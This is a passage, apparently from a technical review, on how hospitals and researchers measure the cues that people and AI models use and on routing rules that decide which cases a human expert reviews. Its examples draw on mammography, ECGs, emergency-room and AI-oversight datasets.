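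Being able to reconstruct a cue from a network does not establish that the network uses it. The time between heartbeats was the easiest measurement to reconstruct from the age network, with 84% of its variation recovered, although it had almost no correlation with age. The network may use heart rate to interpret other parts of the recording, or it may compute heart rate without relying on it.

Laubrock found a large gap between the information in language models' internal activity and the information their answers used. In one task, models judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people paid to invent them. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, separated genuine from invented reviews by 2.5 to 3.0 standard deviations, but the models' own answers separated them by only 0 to 0.9. After their final training, the models tended to treat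 long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail had almost no connection with the truth. They did not use the most informative single cue, which was how often the writer used words such as "I" and "my".

A model can even treat a cue as evidence for the wrong answer. When Laubrock asked models whether short chat messages came from a person or an AI, most of the fully trained models weighted 34 properties of the text in roughly the opposite direction to what those properties actually indicated (G between −0.49 and −0.61). They treated long words and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI, but in these messages people used more long words. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

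Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested separately whether language models recognise a cue and whether they use it. In their scenarios, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked 13 models, in separate prompts, which source had the better record and which claim they supported. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

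| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the exchange (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

All four models could recognise the more reliable source, but their choices ranged from ignoring its record to following it completely. To establish which cues a language model relies on, a hospital therefore has to change each cue and see whether the answer changes, because asking the model whether it noticed a cue does not show whether the cue affected its answer.

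The cue weights also depended on the prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about the sources raised the effect of swapping their records from 1 percentage point to 26. Organising those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64 points. If a hospital measures a model's cue weights and later rewrites its prompt, it may have to measure them again.

### Comparing regions

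For images, researchers can start by comparing which areas matter to people and to models. They can track radiologists' eyes or ask them to mark suspicious areas, then compare the result with a saliency map, which shows the parts of the image that most affect a network's output. The comparison is easy to understand because both results can be shown as pictures.

However, a region can contain many cues. A radiologist and a network may focus on the same mass, the radiologist because of its irregular shape and the network because of its texture. Comparing regions would show perfect agreement even though the two relied on different cues. People and models that focus on the same regions do not necessarily make the same errors either. Sau and colleagues found no shared errors in their heart-rhythm study.

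The maps can also leave out regions that matter. Many methods measure how much the output changes when a small part of the image changes. Suppose a network classifies a mammogram as cancer if it finds either of two clusters of specks, and a mammogram contains both. Altering one cluster doesn't change the output because the other is enough, so the map may highlight neither. Tests that remove one cue at a time have the same weakness. A related problem occurs when the network's predicted probability is already close to 1, because small changes to the image hardly move it.

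Eye tracking also has limits, because a radiologist may look at a lesion for several seconds and decide that it is harmless, or notice a cue without looking directly at it. Some cues may not have a location. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* describes people learning to recognise an overall impression of abnormality, or "gist", in a mammogram. A network trained to detect cancer was worse at distinguishing normal mammograms from those with only this global signal than from those with visible cancers. If people can use such a signal and the network cannot, a comparison of regions would probably miss the difference.

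A map is more informative if researchers alter the regions it highlights and check whether the model's answer changes as expected. Makino and colleagues ran a similar test by removing detail from regions that radiologists had marked and measuring how the networks' answers changed.

### Testing for private information

None of these methods can directly reveal a cue that is missing from the data, but Alur and colleagues developed a test that can detect the influence of such a cue without identifying it. Let X be the recorded facts about a case, Y the outcome and Ŷ the person's answer. If the person knows nothing useful beyond X, their answers should be unrelated to the outcomes among cases with the same X. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it as Y ⊥ Ŷ | X.

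The test has four steps:

1. Pair cases whose recorded facts are identical or nearly so.
2. Count how many errors the person made in these cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the person's two answers, and count the errors again. Repeat this many times.
4. Calculate how often the shuffled answers did at least as well as the real ones.

If the person has no useful information beyond the record, swapping their answers between cases with identical records should improve accuracy as often as it reduces it. If their real answers are more accurate than almost all the shuffled versions, the person probably knew something that the record did not contain.

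Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the gut. They treated the decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, which meant needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and returning to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome. The table compares the physicians with rules that admit every patient whose Glasgow-Blatchford score is above a threshold.

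| Rule | Patients admitted | Overall accuracy | Adverse outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score was more accurate overall than the physicians, who admitted many patients unnecessarily in order to miss very few dangerous cases. But the test also showed that the physicians' decisions reflected useful information that the score did not use. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine recorded facts, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in two. In the other pairs, the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome, so a swap would not have changed the number of errors. None of 1,000 shuffled versions of the decisions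 did as well as the real ones.

However, the physicians' decisions may have influenced the outcomes. The study counted urgent treatment as an adverse outcome, and a patient in hospital can receive urgent treatment that an identical patient at home would not. Admission could therefore be correlated with the outcome even if the physicians had no extra information. Alur and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem because a specialist usually decided on the treatment after the emergency physician had admitted the patient, and because the researchers could see whether patients who went home later returned. This doesn't remove the problem, since some patients who went home may have needed treatment and recovered without it.

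The test also needs nearly identical cases, which is possible with nine facts but not with mammograms, since no two are alike. Researchers can instead pair cases to which the model gave the same score, and test whether the person adds anything to that particular model. A positive result would no longer imply private information, because the person might be using something in the image that the model had overlooked. This hardly matters for routing, since the person could help in either case.

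A positive result shows only that the person has something to add in some cases. A routing rule has to identify those cases, and one way is to look for groups of cases that a model cannot tell apart but a person can.

### From different cues to different errors

Even if researchers have measured the cues perfectly, whether the person's and the model's errors will differ still depends on how the cues relate to the truth. Three simple mathematical examples show how much the result can vary. In each one, the person and the model estimate a number, and an error is the difference between the estimate and the truth.

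In the first model, the truth is the sum of two independent cues, x₁ + x₂. The person uses only x₁ and the model uses only x₂, so the person's error is −x₂ and the model's error is −x₁. Because the cues are independent, relying on different cues leads to uncorrelated errors in this model.

In the second example, the truth is again x₁ + x₂, but the person and the model each use both cues. The person answers 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the model answers 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. The person's error is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ and the model's is exactly the opposite, so their errors have a correlation of −1 and the average of the two answers is always right. The cosine similarity of their weights is 0.6, compared with 0 in the first example, so they use the cues more similarly even though their errors are more strongly opposed.

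In the third, the person and the model use separate cues, but something disturbs both cues. Dense breast tissue, for example, might obscure both the outline of a mass and the texture around it. Each cue equals the truth plus a shared disturbance and its own noise. If the disturbance and the noise have equal variance, half of the variance in each error is shared, so the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

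Hospitals often need a yes-or-no answer instead of a number. The next table adds results for the question of whether the truth is above zero, with each side answering yes when its estimate is above zero. The calculation assumes all quantities are normally distributed with a mean of zero. The truth has a variance of 2 in every model. The two cues in the first two models have a variance of 1, as do the disturbance and noise in the third.

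| Model | Correlation of numerical errors | Each wrong on yes or no | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cues | 0 | 25% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Same cues, different weights | −1 | 14.8% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Separate cues, shared disturbance | 0.5 | 25% | 13.5% | 6.3% |

In the first two models, the person and the model never give the same wrong answer. The truth is the sum of their estimates in the first and the average in the second, so when both estimates have the same sign, the truth has that sign too. In the third, they are both wrong more than twice as often as independence would predict, even though they use separate cues. If separate noise of the same size replaced the shared disturbance, both would still be wrong in 8.3% of cases, because cases close to zero are hard for both.

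The third model therefore shows that the two sides can use different cues and still make the same errors. They can also make different errors with the same cues, as in the second model, where only the weights differ. Even with identical weights, each side's own random slips can produce uncorrelated numerical errors.

Real cases probably combine all of these situations. The blood-thinner example is close to the first. The mammograms of breast cancer survivors may be closer to the third, because the radiologists missed many of the same cancers as the program despite their extra information. A hospital can use cue measurements to decide which kinds of cases, such as blurred mammograms, to include in an audit, but it still has to count the errors.

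### Shortcuts and new signs of disease

A cue that a model relies on but people ignore may be a shortcut, a feature that happened to accompany the disease in the training data. Makino and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier, approved for use in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' markings on the skin with melanoma. Its false-positive rate rose by 40% in tests on outside data. They also mention a pneumonia classifier that relied on differences between hospitals in how common the disease was.

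The cue may also be a real sign of disease that nobody has noticed. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* notes that networks may detect clinically relevant patterns that clinicians do not readily see. For example, Attia and colleagues describe identifying age and sex from an ECG as tasks that people cannot do, but checking the networks' predictions against patient records shows that the networks found real information.

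The cue measurement looks the same whether a model's cue is spurious or a real sign that people miss. In a preprint with the same title as their published study, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) wrote that the fine detail their networks used for microcalcifications might be spurious or might be a new sign of cancer. For soft tissue lesions, they called the detail spurious because radiologists did well without it, but a cue can be unnecessary and still be informative. The published version no longer called the detail spurious, and it described the microcalcification results as inconclusive.

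Only outcomes, such as biopsy results or later diagnoses, can settle the question. If researchers scored the model against radiologists' readings instead, they would count a real new sign as an error whenever the radiologists missed it. Researchers could also reverse the test that Alur and colleagues designed, by pairing cases that look the same to people and checking whether the model's answers still predict the outcomes.

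Outcomes from the hospitals that supplied the training data may not be enough to reveal a shortcut. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital, recognising that hospital's images will seem a useful way to predict it, and the model will fail only where that link no longer holds. Researchers therefore need outcomes from cases in which the suspected shortcut and the disease occur separately, such as harmless moles with surgical markings or patients from a new hospital.

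In the German credit data, Weller and Barkett found that an applicant's sex and marital status counted about as much as length of employment in past decisions. The language models they tested relied less on these characteristics. Sending cases to people because they weight these characteristics differently from models could bring back the discrimination that the lender wanted to avoid.

A hospital that finds a cue only its model uses cannot tell from this alone whether a radiologist should review the cases that contain it. If the cue is a shortcut, a radiologist who ignores it should review those cases, but if it is a real sign of cancer, the same radiologist may dismiss cancers that the model correctly found.

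## Rules that decide which cases a person reviews

To route a case well, a rule has to compare the person's chance of being right with the model's before the person has seen the case. The best possible rule assigns each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. Practical rules approximate this using the information a hospital has.

### The ideal rule

Let x stand for everything the rule can see about a case, such as the scan and the model's output. Let c be the cost of one review, measured in errors. If c is 0.05, for example, the hospital would accept 20 reviews to prevent one error. If the model's answer stands, the expected cost is 1 − P(model right | x). If a person reviews the case and their answer stands, it is 1 − P(person right | x) + c. The hospital should therefore send the case to a person when:

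P(person right | x) − P(model right | x) > c

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that no rule with the same information can make fewer errors when reviews are free, and they note that a cost is easy to add. Cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out of the difference, so the same rule can be written as:

P(model-only error | x) − P(person-only error | x) > c

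In the invented audit of 1,000 cases, the model makes 75 errors. The person would correct 60 of them but get 80 other cases wrong. The table shows the results when the person reviews different sets of cases.

| Cases a person reviews | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| All 1,000 | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| A random 200 | 12 | 16 | 79 |
| 200 chosen by a good rule | 42 | 16 | 49 |
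| Only the 60 model-only errors (oracle router) | 60 | 0 | 15 |

Reviewing a well-chosen fifth of the cases removes about a third of the errors, but reviewing a random fifth leaves more errors than reviewing none. All five rows use the same audit, so the error overlap is the same in each. Given this overlap, a rule can leave as few as 15 errors or as many as 155, the maximum occurring when it sends the person exactly the 80 cases that only the person gets wrong. The overlap does not determine where in that range a particular rule will fall.

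The good rule prevents 26 errors with 200 reviews, or one for about every eight reviews, but some of those reviews may add errors. Suppose that in 100 of the 200 cases, only the model is wrong in 38 and only the person is wrong in 6, while in the other 100, only the model is wrong in 4 and only the person in 10. Reviewing just the first hundred would leave 43 errors instead of 49, with half as many reviews. A rule's designer therefore has to compare the model's errors with the person's in the smallest groups of cases that the data can support.

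A hospital may also have a fixed limit on how many cases people can review. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) proved in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that the best strategy is then to send the cases with the largest expected benefit from review until the limit is reached or the expected benefit falls to zero.

### Confidence and risk scores

The simplest rule sends a case to a person if the model's confidence is below a threshold. It needs no record of how people perform. It matches the ideal rule only if the model's confidence is accurate and the person is equally likely to be right on every case. If the same cases are hard for both the person and the model, the rule can send people the cases where they do worse than the model, as with the 100 hard cases in the earlier example.

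Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a rule for mammograms in which the algorithm decides the exams it is certain about and refers the rest to a radiologist. The Dutch rule from Verboom and colleagues, described at the start, does the same but uses a separate measure of uncertainty, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. They compared several measures and chose the entropy of the model's average probability of cancer for the most suspicious region. Entropy is zero when the probability is 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5.

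The researchers set the thresholds on half of the women and tested the rule on the other half. According to RSNA, the rule would have recalled 23.6 women and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under standard double reading. The model would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Its AUC, which measures how well its scores rank exams with cancer above those without, was 0.96 on exams classed as certain and 0.87 on those classed as uncertain. The uncertainty measure therefore identified exams on which the model was less reliable.

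Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that Verboom found radiologists also made more mistakes when the model was uncertain, so they were not necessarily better than the model on those exams. On the exams about which the model was certain, two radiologists would have caught slightly more of the cancers (88.9%, compared with the model's 85.4%). Leaving those exams to the model makes sense mainly because it saves two readings each time. The rule reduced work at roughly constant accuracy, which is a different benefit from correcting the model's errors.

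Other screening rules use a risk score, which estimates how likely cancer is rather than how unsure the model is. The two measures can select different exams. In the Dutch data, cancer was about as common among the uncertain exams (8.6 per 1,000) as among the certain ones (9.8), whereas a risk score concentrates the cancers in a small group of exams.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated such rules on 122,969 past Norwegian exams that a model had scored from 1 to 10. When the simulation treated scores of 1 to 5 as normal and had two radiologists read the others, reading volume fell by half. Recalls fell from 3.2% of exams to 2.6%, and cancers found at screening fell from 0.61% to 0.60%, because radiologists had caught hardly any cancers among the low-scoring exams but had needlessly recalled many healthy women. Treating scores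 up to 9 as normal lowered detection too much, to 0.53%.

The strongest trial evidence comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the trial's rule assigned one radiologist to exams the model scored 1 to 9 and two to exams it scored 10. The model also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

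| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports the detection rates and the 44.2% reduction in reading. The other figures come from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. But the trial met its aim of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%.

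MASAI is good evidence for the procedure as a whole but weak evidence for its routing rule. A 44.2% reduction in readings implies that only about one exam in nine had a second reader. Removing the second reader from the other exams cannot by itself have increased the number of cancers found, so the increase probably came from the model's marks and scores. Because a radiologist looked at every exam, the trial did not test whether the model's answer is safe to use without human review.

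### Learning to defer

The ideal rule depends on both the model's and the person's chance of being right, but confidence and risk scores leave out the person's. Learning to defer estimates both by training a model together with a rule that hands some cases to a person. For each case, the training data must contain the input, the correct answer and a person's answer.

Mozannar and Sontag do this by adding one output to an ordinary classifier. If there are K possible diagnoses, the network has K + 1 outputs, and the extra one means "ask the person". The outputs are positive scores that sum to 1. Training minimises this quantity, averaged over the cases:

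loss = −log(score of the correct diagnosis) − [person right] × log(score of asking)

The bracket is 1 if the person was right about the case and 0 if not, so the network learns to give "ask" a high score on the kinds of cases that people get right. Let q be the person's chance of being right, given x. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the scores settle at:

score of diagnosis i = P(i | x) / (1 + q)

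score of asking = q / (1 + q)

Choosing the option with the highest score is then the ideal rule when asking a person carries no penalty. For example, if a scan has a 70% chance of showing disease and people judge about 80% of such scans correctly, the scores are 0.39 for disease, 0.17 for no disease and 0.44 for asking a person, so a person reviews the case.

Training the model and the routing rule together lets a limited model specialize in cases that people find difficult. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a simulated expert knew five of ten categories of images and guessed the rest. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system was right 70.1% of the time. A system that trained separate models of the answer and of the expert, then followed whichever was more confident, was right 62.3% of the time.

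The advantage of training the model and the rule together may matter less for modern models. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, analysed how much a system can lose if developers train the model first and the rule afterwards. The possible loss shrinks as the model becomes more flexible relative to the rule. A hospital may therefore lose little by buying a powerful ready-made model and adding a rule later.

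The record of human answers is harder to obtain. Charusaie and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia-diagnosis system deployed at a new hospital, where it has to learn the strengths and weaknesses of unfamiliar radiologists. They propose choosing the training cases that would reveal most about where a particular expert fails, so that the expert has to label fewer cases. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method mostly on simulated experts, including for chest X-rays. Their results show that the method can learn a known pattern of expertise, but real radiologists may have less regular patterns.

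A rule that raises accuracy can also make errors less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag offensive tweets and measured the gap between the rates at which each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The rate for African-American English was higher by 0.23 for the classifier alone and by 0.03 for a simulated moderator. When a rule gave each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident, the gap rose to 0.45, an increase that separate audits of the classifier and the moderator would not have revealed.

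### When the person sees something the rule does not

Private information limits learning to defer, because the deferral rule may not be able to recognise the cases that people handle best. Mozannar and Sontag say that identifying these cases is the hard part of the task.

Suppose that 30 of 100 elderly patients with bleeding in the gut take blood thinners. Physicians judge 90% of these 30 cases correctly, and the model 60%. For the other 70 patients, physicians judge 70% correctly and the model 80%. A rule based on blood thinner use could send only the 30 to physicians, which would prevent nine errors compared with using the model for everyone. A rule based only on age must treat all 100 patients alike. Sending them all to physicians would prevent two errors, since physicians judge 76 cases correctly and the model 74, and would require more than three times as many reviews.

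Pugnana and colleagues show that routing can fail to improve accuracy even when the person and the model have different, useful information. In their example, a patient has one of four possible diagnoses, each matching one combination of two yes-or-no facts. The model uses only one fact, perhaps from the patient's vital signs, and the physician uses only the other, perhaps from the patient's history. Each can exclude two diagnoses and picks at random between the remaining two, so every routing rule gives the correct diagnosis half the time.

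A system that combined the two facts would always be right. Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose "learning to ask", in which the physician gives information, such as a test result, a note or a diagnosis, to a second model that also has the original input. If a hospital knows that its model lacks a particular cue, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, asking a nurse to record it may help more than asking a physician to take over the decision.

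### A rule for locked models

Hospitals usually cannot retrain a commercial model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a rule designed for this situation. Its only input is the model's confidence score. To build it, the researchers needed the score, the result of the clinicians' usual procedure, and the correct answer for each of a set of past cases.

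For each score z, the rule compares how well clinicians and the model did on past patients with scores near z. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of sensitivity relative to specificity. The table shows the comparison, with sick patients counted as a share of all sick patients and healthy patients as a share of all healthy patients.

| Model's answer at score z | Gain from asking clinicians | Loss from asking clinicians |
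|---|---|---|
| Disease | (1 − λ) × healthy patients they would clear | λ × sick patients they would miss |
| No disease | λ × sick patients they would catch | (1 − λ) × healthy patients they would flag |

The gain minus the loss is the "advantage", and CoDoC sends the case to clinicians when the advantage is positive. This is the ideal rule with x reduced to a single number and separate weights for the two kinds of error.

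Estimating the advantage is difficult because cancers are rare. In the British breast-screening data, the set used to fit the rule had 12,169 exams but only 243 cancers. Many pairs of thresholds would work equally well on so few cancers but perform differently on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smoothed the distributions of scores, so that each estimate also drew on patients with similar scores.

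The test of CoDoC used the past exams of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. When CoDoC could pass exams to the usual double reading, one version reduced false alarms from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women without lowering sensitivity, and it needed 1.4 fewer human readings per exam. These are retrospective results with a model from several years ago, and radiologists who received only the selected exams might have read them differently.

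The tuberculosis results show the limit of a single score. Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that read chest X-rays. It reduced false alarms for three, but for the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have improved significantly on whichever was better, the clinicians or the model. Such a rule always routes two patients with the same score the same way, even if one has a cue that clinicians handle well and the other does not.

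### Cases that models cannot tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases in which models can't improve their predictions any further, then check whether people can. The earlier test for private information needed patients with nearly identical records. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* shows that grouping the 2,893 emergency-room patients by the nine recorded facts produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of people, too few to show which patients the physicians know something extra about.

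Alur and colleagues therefore group cases that look the same to a set of models, even if their records differ. Let F be the set of models a hospital could use, Y the outcome (between 0 and 1) and f(X) a model's prediction. A group S is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in F:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

In words, once we know that a case belongs to S, no model's prediction says much more about the outcome. The method has three steps:

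1. Divide all cases into groups that are each α-indistinguishable.
2. Within each group, use past cases to fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the person's answer, Ŷ.
3. For a new case, find its group and apply that group's formula to the person's answer.

If the person's answers are unrelated to the outcomes in a group, the formula ignores them, and the hospital need not ask. If they are related, the formula beats every model in F. For a straight-line formula, γ + βŶ, Alur and colleagues prove that in each group:

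(formula's mean squared error) + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ (any model's mean squared error) + 2α

Within the group, a model in F can reduce the squared error below the variance of Y by at most 2α, because its predictions hardly vary with the outcome. The best straight line fitted to the person's predictions Ŷ reduces it by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). Since Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so this reduction is at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)². Suppose half of a group's patients are sick and a physician, who also calls half of them sick, is right 70% of the time. The covariance is 0.1, so the line fitted to the physician's answers lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.21, which no model in F could do if α is close to zero.

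Alur and colleagues applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, and the majority vote of five other radiologists served as the reference standard. All eight models predicted atelectasis in 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), so their predictions could not distinguish these X-rays from one another. The radiologists correctly ruled out atelectasis in some of these patients but missed it in some who had it.

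| Radiologist | Sick patients identified | Healthy patients identified | Model errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 18 | 17 |
| 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 20 | 29 |
| 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 8 | 7 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with 106 sick and 42 healthy patients. Alur and colleagues report that all three radiologists outperformed every model on this group, using a correlation measure that gives zero to anyone who always answers "present". But if both kinds of error count equally, using the first or third radiologist's answers instead of the models' would have prevented one error, and using the second's would have added nine.

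The radiologists' answers were informative but not good enough to replace the models'. When the first radiologist said "absent", 17 of 35 patients had the condition, compared with 89 of 113 when the radiologist said "present". A hospital could use these answers to adjust the probability of disease or to choose patients for another scan. Indistinguishable groups show where a person can add information, but deciding whether to hand over the case still requires the ideal rule's comparison.

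The finding shows a weakness of confidence thresholds. A rule that sends only doubtful cases to people would probably skip these X-rays because all eight models agreed, even though they were wrong about 42 of the 148. The radiologists saw only the images and might have corrected more errors with the other information available at the bedside. However, a panel of radiologists also set the reference standard, which may have favoured the radiologists in the study.

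Finding the groups is easy with eight fixed models but can be difficult with a large family of possible models. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* did this for emergency room patients by limiting F to small decision trees, which use the answers to up to three questions about a patient. This reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups, few enough for a hospital to examine one at a time.

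### Sending disagreements to a second person

Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements between clinician and model to an independent second clinician for arbitration. In the audit example, if each case has only two possible answers, there are 140 disagreements, and the model is right in 80 of them. Arbitration therefore beats the model alone only if the second clinician is right in more than 57% of the disagreements. If the second clinician is right in 70%, arbitration leaves 57 errors, including the 15 that the first clinician and the model share, and takes 1,140 readings. The good routing rule leaves 49 errors and takes 200 readings.

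*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this procedure on ten datasets, including skin cancer, colonoscopy and deepfakes, with more than 41,000 human judgements. The test was a simulation that combined the answers of people who had worked without the model. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the model's advice, and it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

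The procedure was much weaker when the model was wrong. The second person supported the model in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those in which it was wrong. Disagreements in which the model was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. These averages imply that the second person was right in about 62% of disagreements, no more often than the model. The procedure improved on the way people use advice, but on average it seems to have added little to what the model would have achieved alone. It may still do better where the second person is an expert, and Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to senior staff.

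Predicting disagreements before anyone reads the case would save more work. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) explored this with data from a chest X-ray system already in use, where radiologists and the model disagreed in 6.5% of cases. But a disagreement does not show who is right. In the audit example, a perfect predictor would send all 140 disagreements to the person. If the person's answers were final, 95 errors would remain, as many as if the person had read all 1,000 cases and 20 more than if nobody had read any.

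### Routing by cues

These rules select cases using confidence, risk, past performance or disagreement. Each may reflect a difference in the cues that people and models use, but none measures it. Amoei and colleagues come closer by proposing that reviewers look for signs of particular failures, such as unsupported citations, answers that change between runs and unusual presentations of a disease. These signs indicate that a model may be failing, but not that a person would do better.

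A rule based on cues could build on the removal experiments described earlier. Makino and colleagues found that their networks used fine detail that radiologists did not need to recognise soft tissue lesions. A hospital with such a model could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the original mammogram.
2. Remove the fine detail and run it again.
3. Make an irrelevant change of similar size and run it a third time.
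4. If removing the detail changes the answer and the irrelevant change does not, send the exam to a radiologist.

The extra runs take no human time, and the rule can be applied before anyone has seen the exam. It would select exams on which the model's answer depends on something the radiologist ignores, so it in effect predicts disagreement and has the same weakness. Suppose the rule flags 50 cases in the audit example. If the cue is a shortcut, these might include 20 model-only and 5 person-only errors, and sending them to a person would cut total errors from 75 to 60. If the cue is a real sign of disease that people miss, the numbers might be reversed, and the total would rise to 90.

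Twenty-five such errors, taken from past cases with known outcomes and unaided human answers, would be enough to distinguish a split of 20 to 5 from an even one, but not a split of 14 to 11. The hospital could also add the result of the removal test to a learned rule as an input. Training on the outcomes would then show whether the person or the model is more often right when the removal changes the answer, and whether this differs between, for example, masses and microcalcifications.

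The removal test cannot find cases where the person has a cue that the model lacks. To find those, the hospital would need to flag the cue itself, such as a change since an earlier mammogram, and it can do so only if someone has recorded that cue.

The removal test might also measure only the model's confidence, with more work than reading its probability directly. If that probability is close to the threshold, almost any loss of information can change the answer. A fair trial would therefore give a cue-based rule, a confidence threshold and random selection the same number of reviews, and count the model-only and person-only errors among the cases each one sends to review. Amoei and colleagues call for a similar study that would prospectively compare targeted review with uniform review and with review triggered by accuracy.

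## Why tested routers capture little of the available gain

Routing rules can save radiologists' time in breast screening, but using people to correct a model's errors is harder. Shi and colleagues tested this on a large set of tasks related to AI safety. People working alone correctly answered more than a third of the cases the model got wrong, yet the routing rules gained almost nothing on average.

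### A test on eight datasets

The test used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, chosen to resemble the work of overseeing AI systems. In one dataset, raters judge whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, and in another, whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive. Others cover factual questions, cultural knowledge and which of two replies a user preferred. The 416 raters were crowd workers from the online platform Prolific, not experts in these subjects. At least three of them answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The table compares the human answer with Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

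| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% |
| Model-only error | 12.7% |
| Person-only error | 15.5% |
| Shared error | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. An oracle router, which picks the right answer whenever either gives it, would reach 78.0%. Both were therefore wrong on 22.0% of questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. People still complemented the model better than a second model did. On the questions held back for testing, the correlation between errors (phi) was 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash.

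Shi and colleagues tried three main rules. One compares the two confidences, another applies a threshold to the model's confidence, and the third uses both confidences to estimate each side's chance of being right. Combining these rules with different datasets, confidence measures, ways of rescaling confidence and human–model pairings gave 260 configurations. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

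That comparison is demanding because a user would have to know in advance whether people or the model did better on each dataset. The results look slightly better when all the test questions are pooled. Taking the answer from whichever was more confident, Sonnet or the unassisted raters, raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. An oracle router would have reached 79.1%, so the rule captured less than a tenth of the available gain.

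Some rules hardly used people. With Gemini, the third rule always chose the model and missed all 418 errors that people could have corrected. The threshold rule chose people on 54 of 3,163 questions. These choices are sensible when the signal is too weak to identify which answers to replace, because keeping the stronger source's answers then gives the best results.

An earlier study with different tasks and a different model, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%, but the study was too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance.

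### Limits of the signals

A confidence threshold works only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. The AUC (also called AUROC), used earlier for face comparison, can measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Shi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. For the human raters, they used agreement as the measure of confidence, and its AUC was 0.64.

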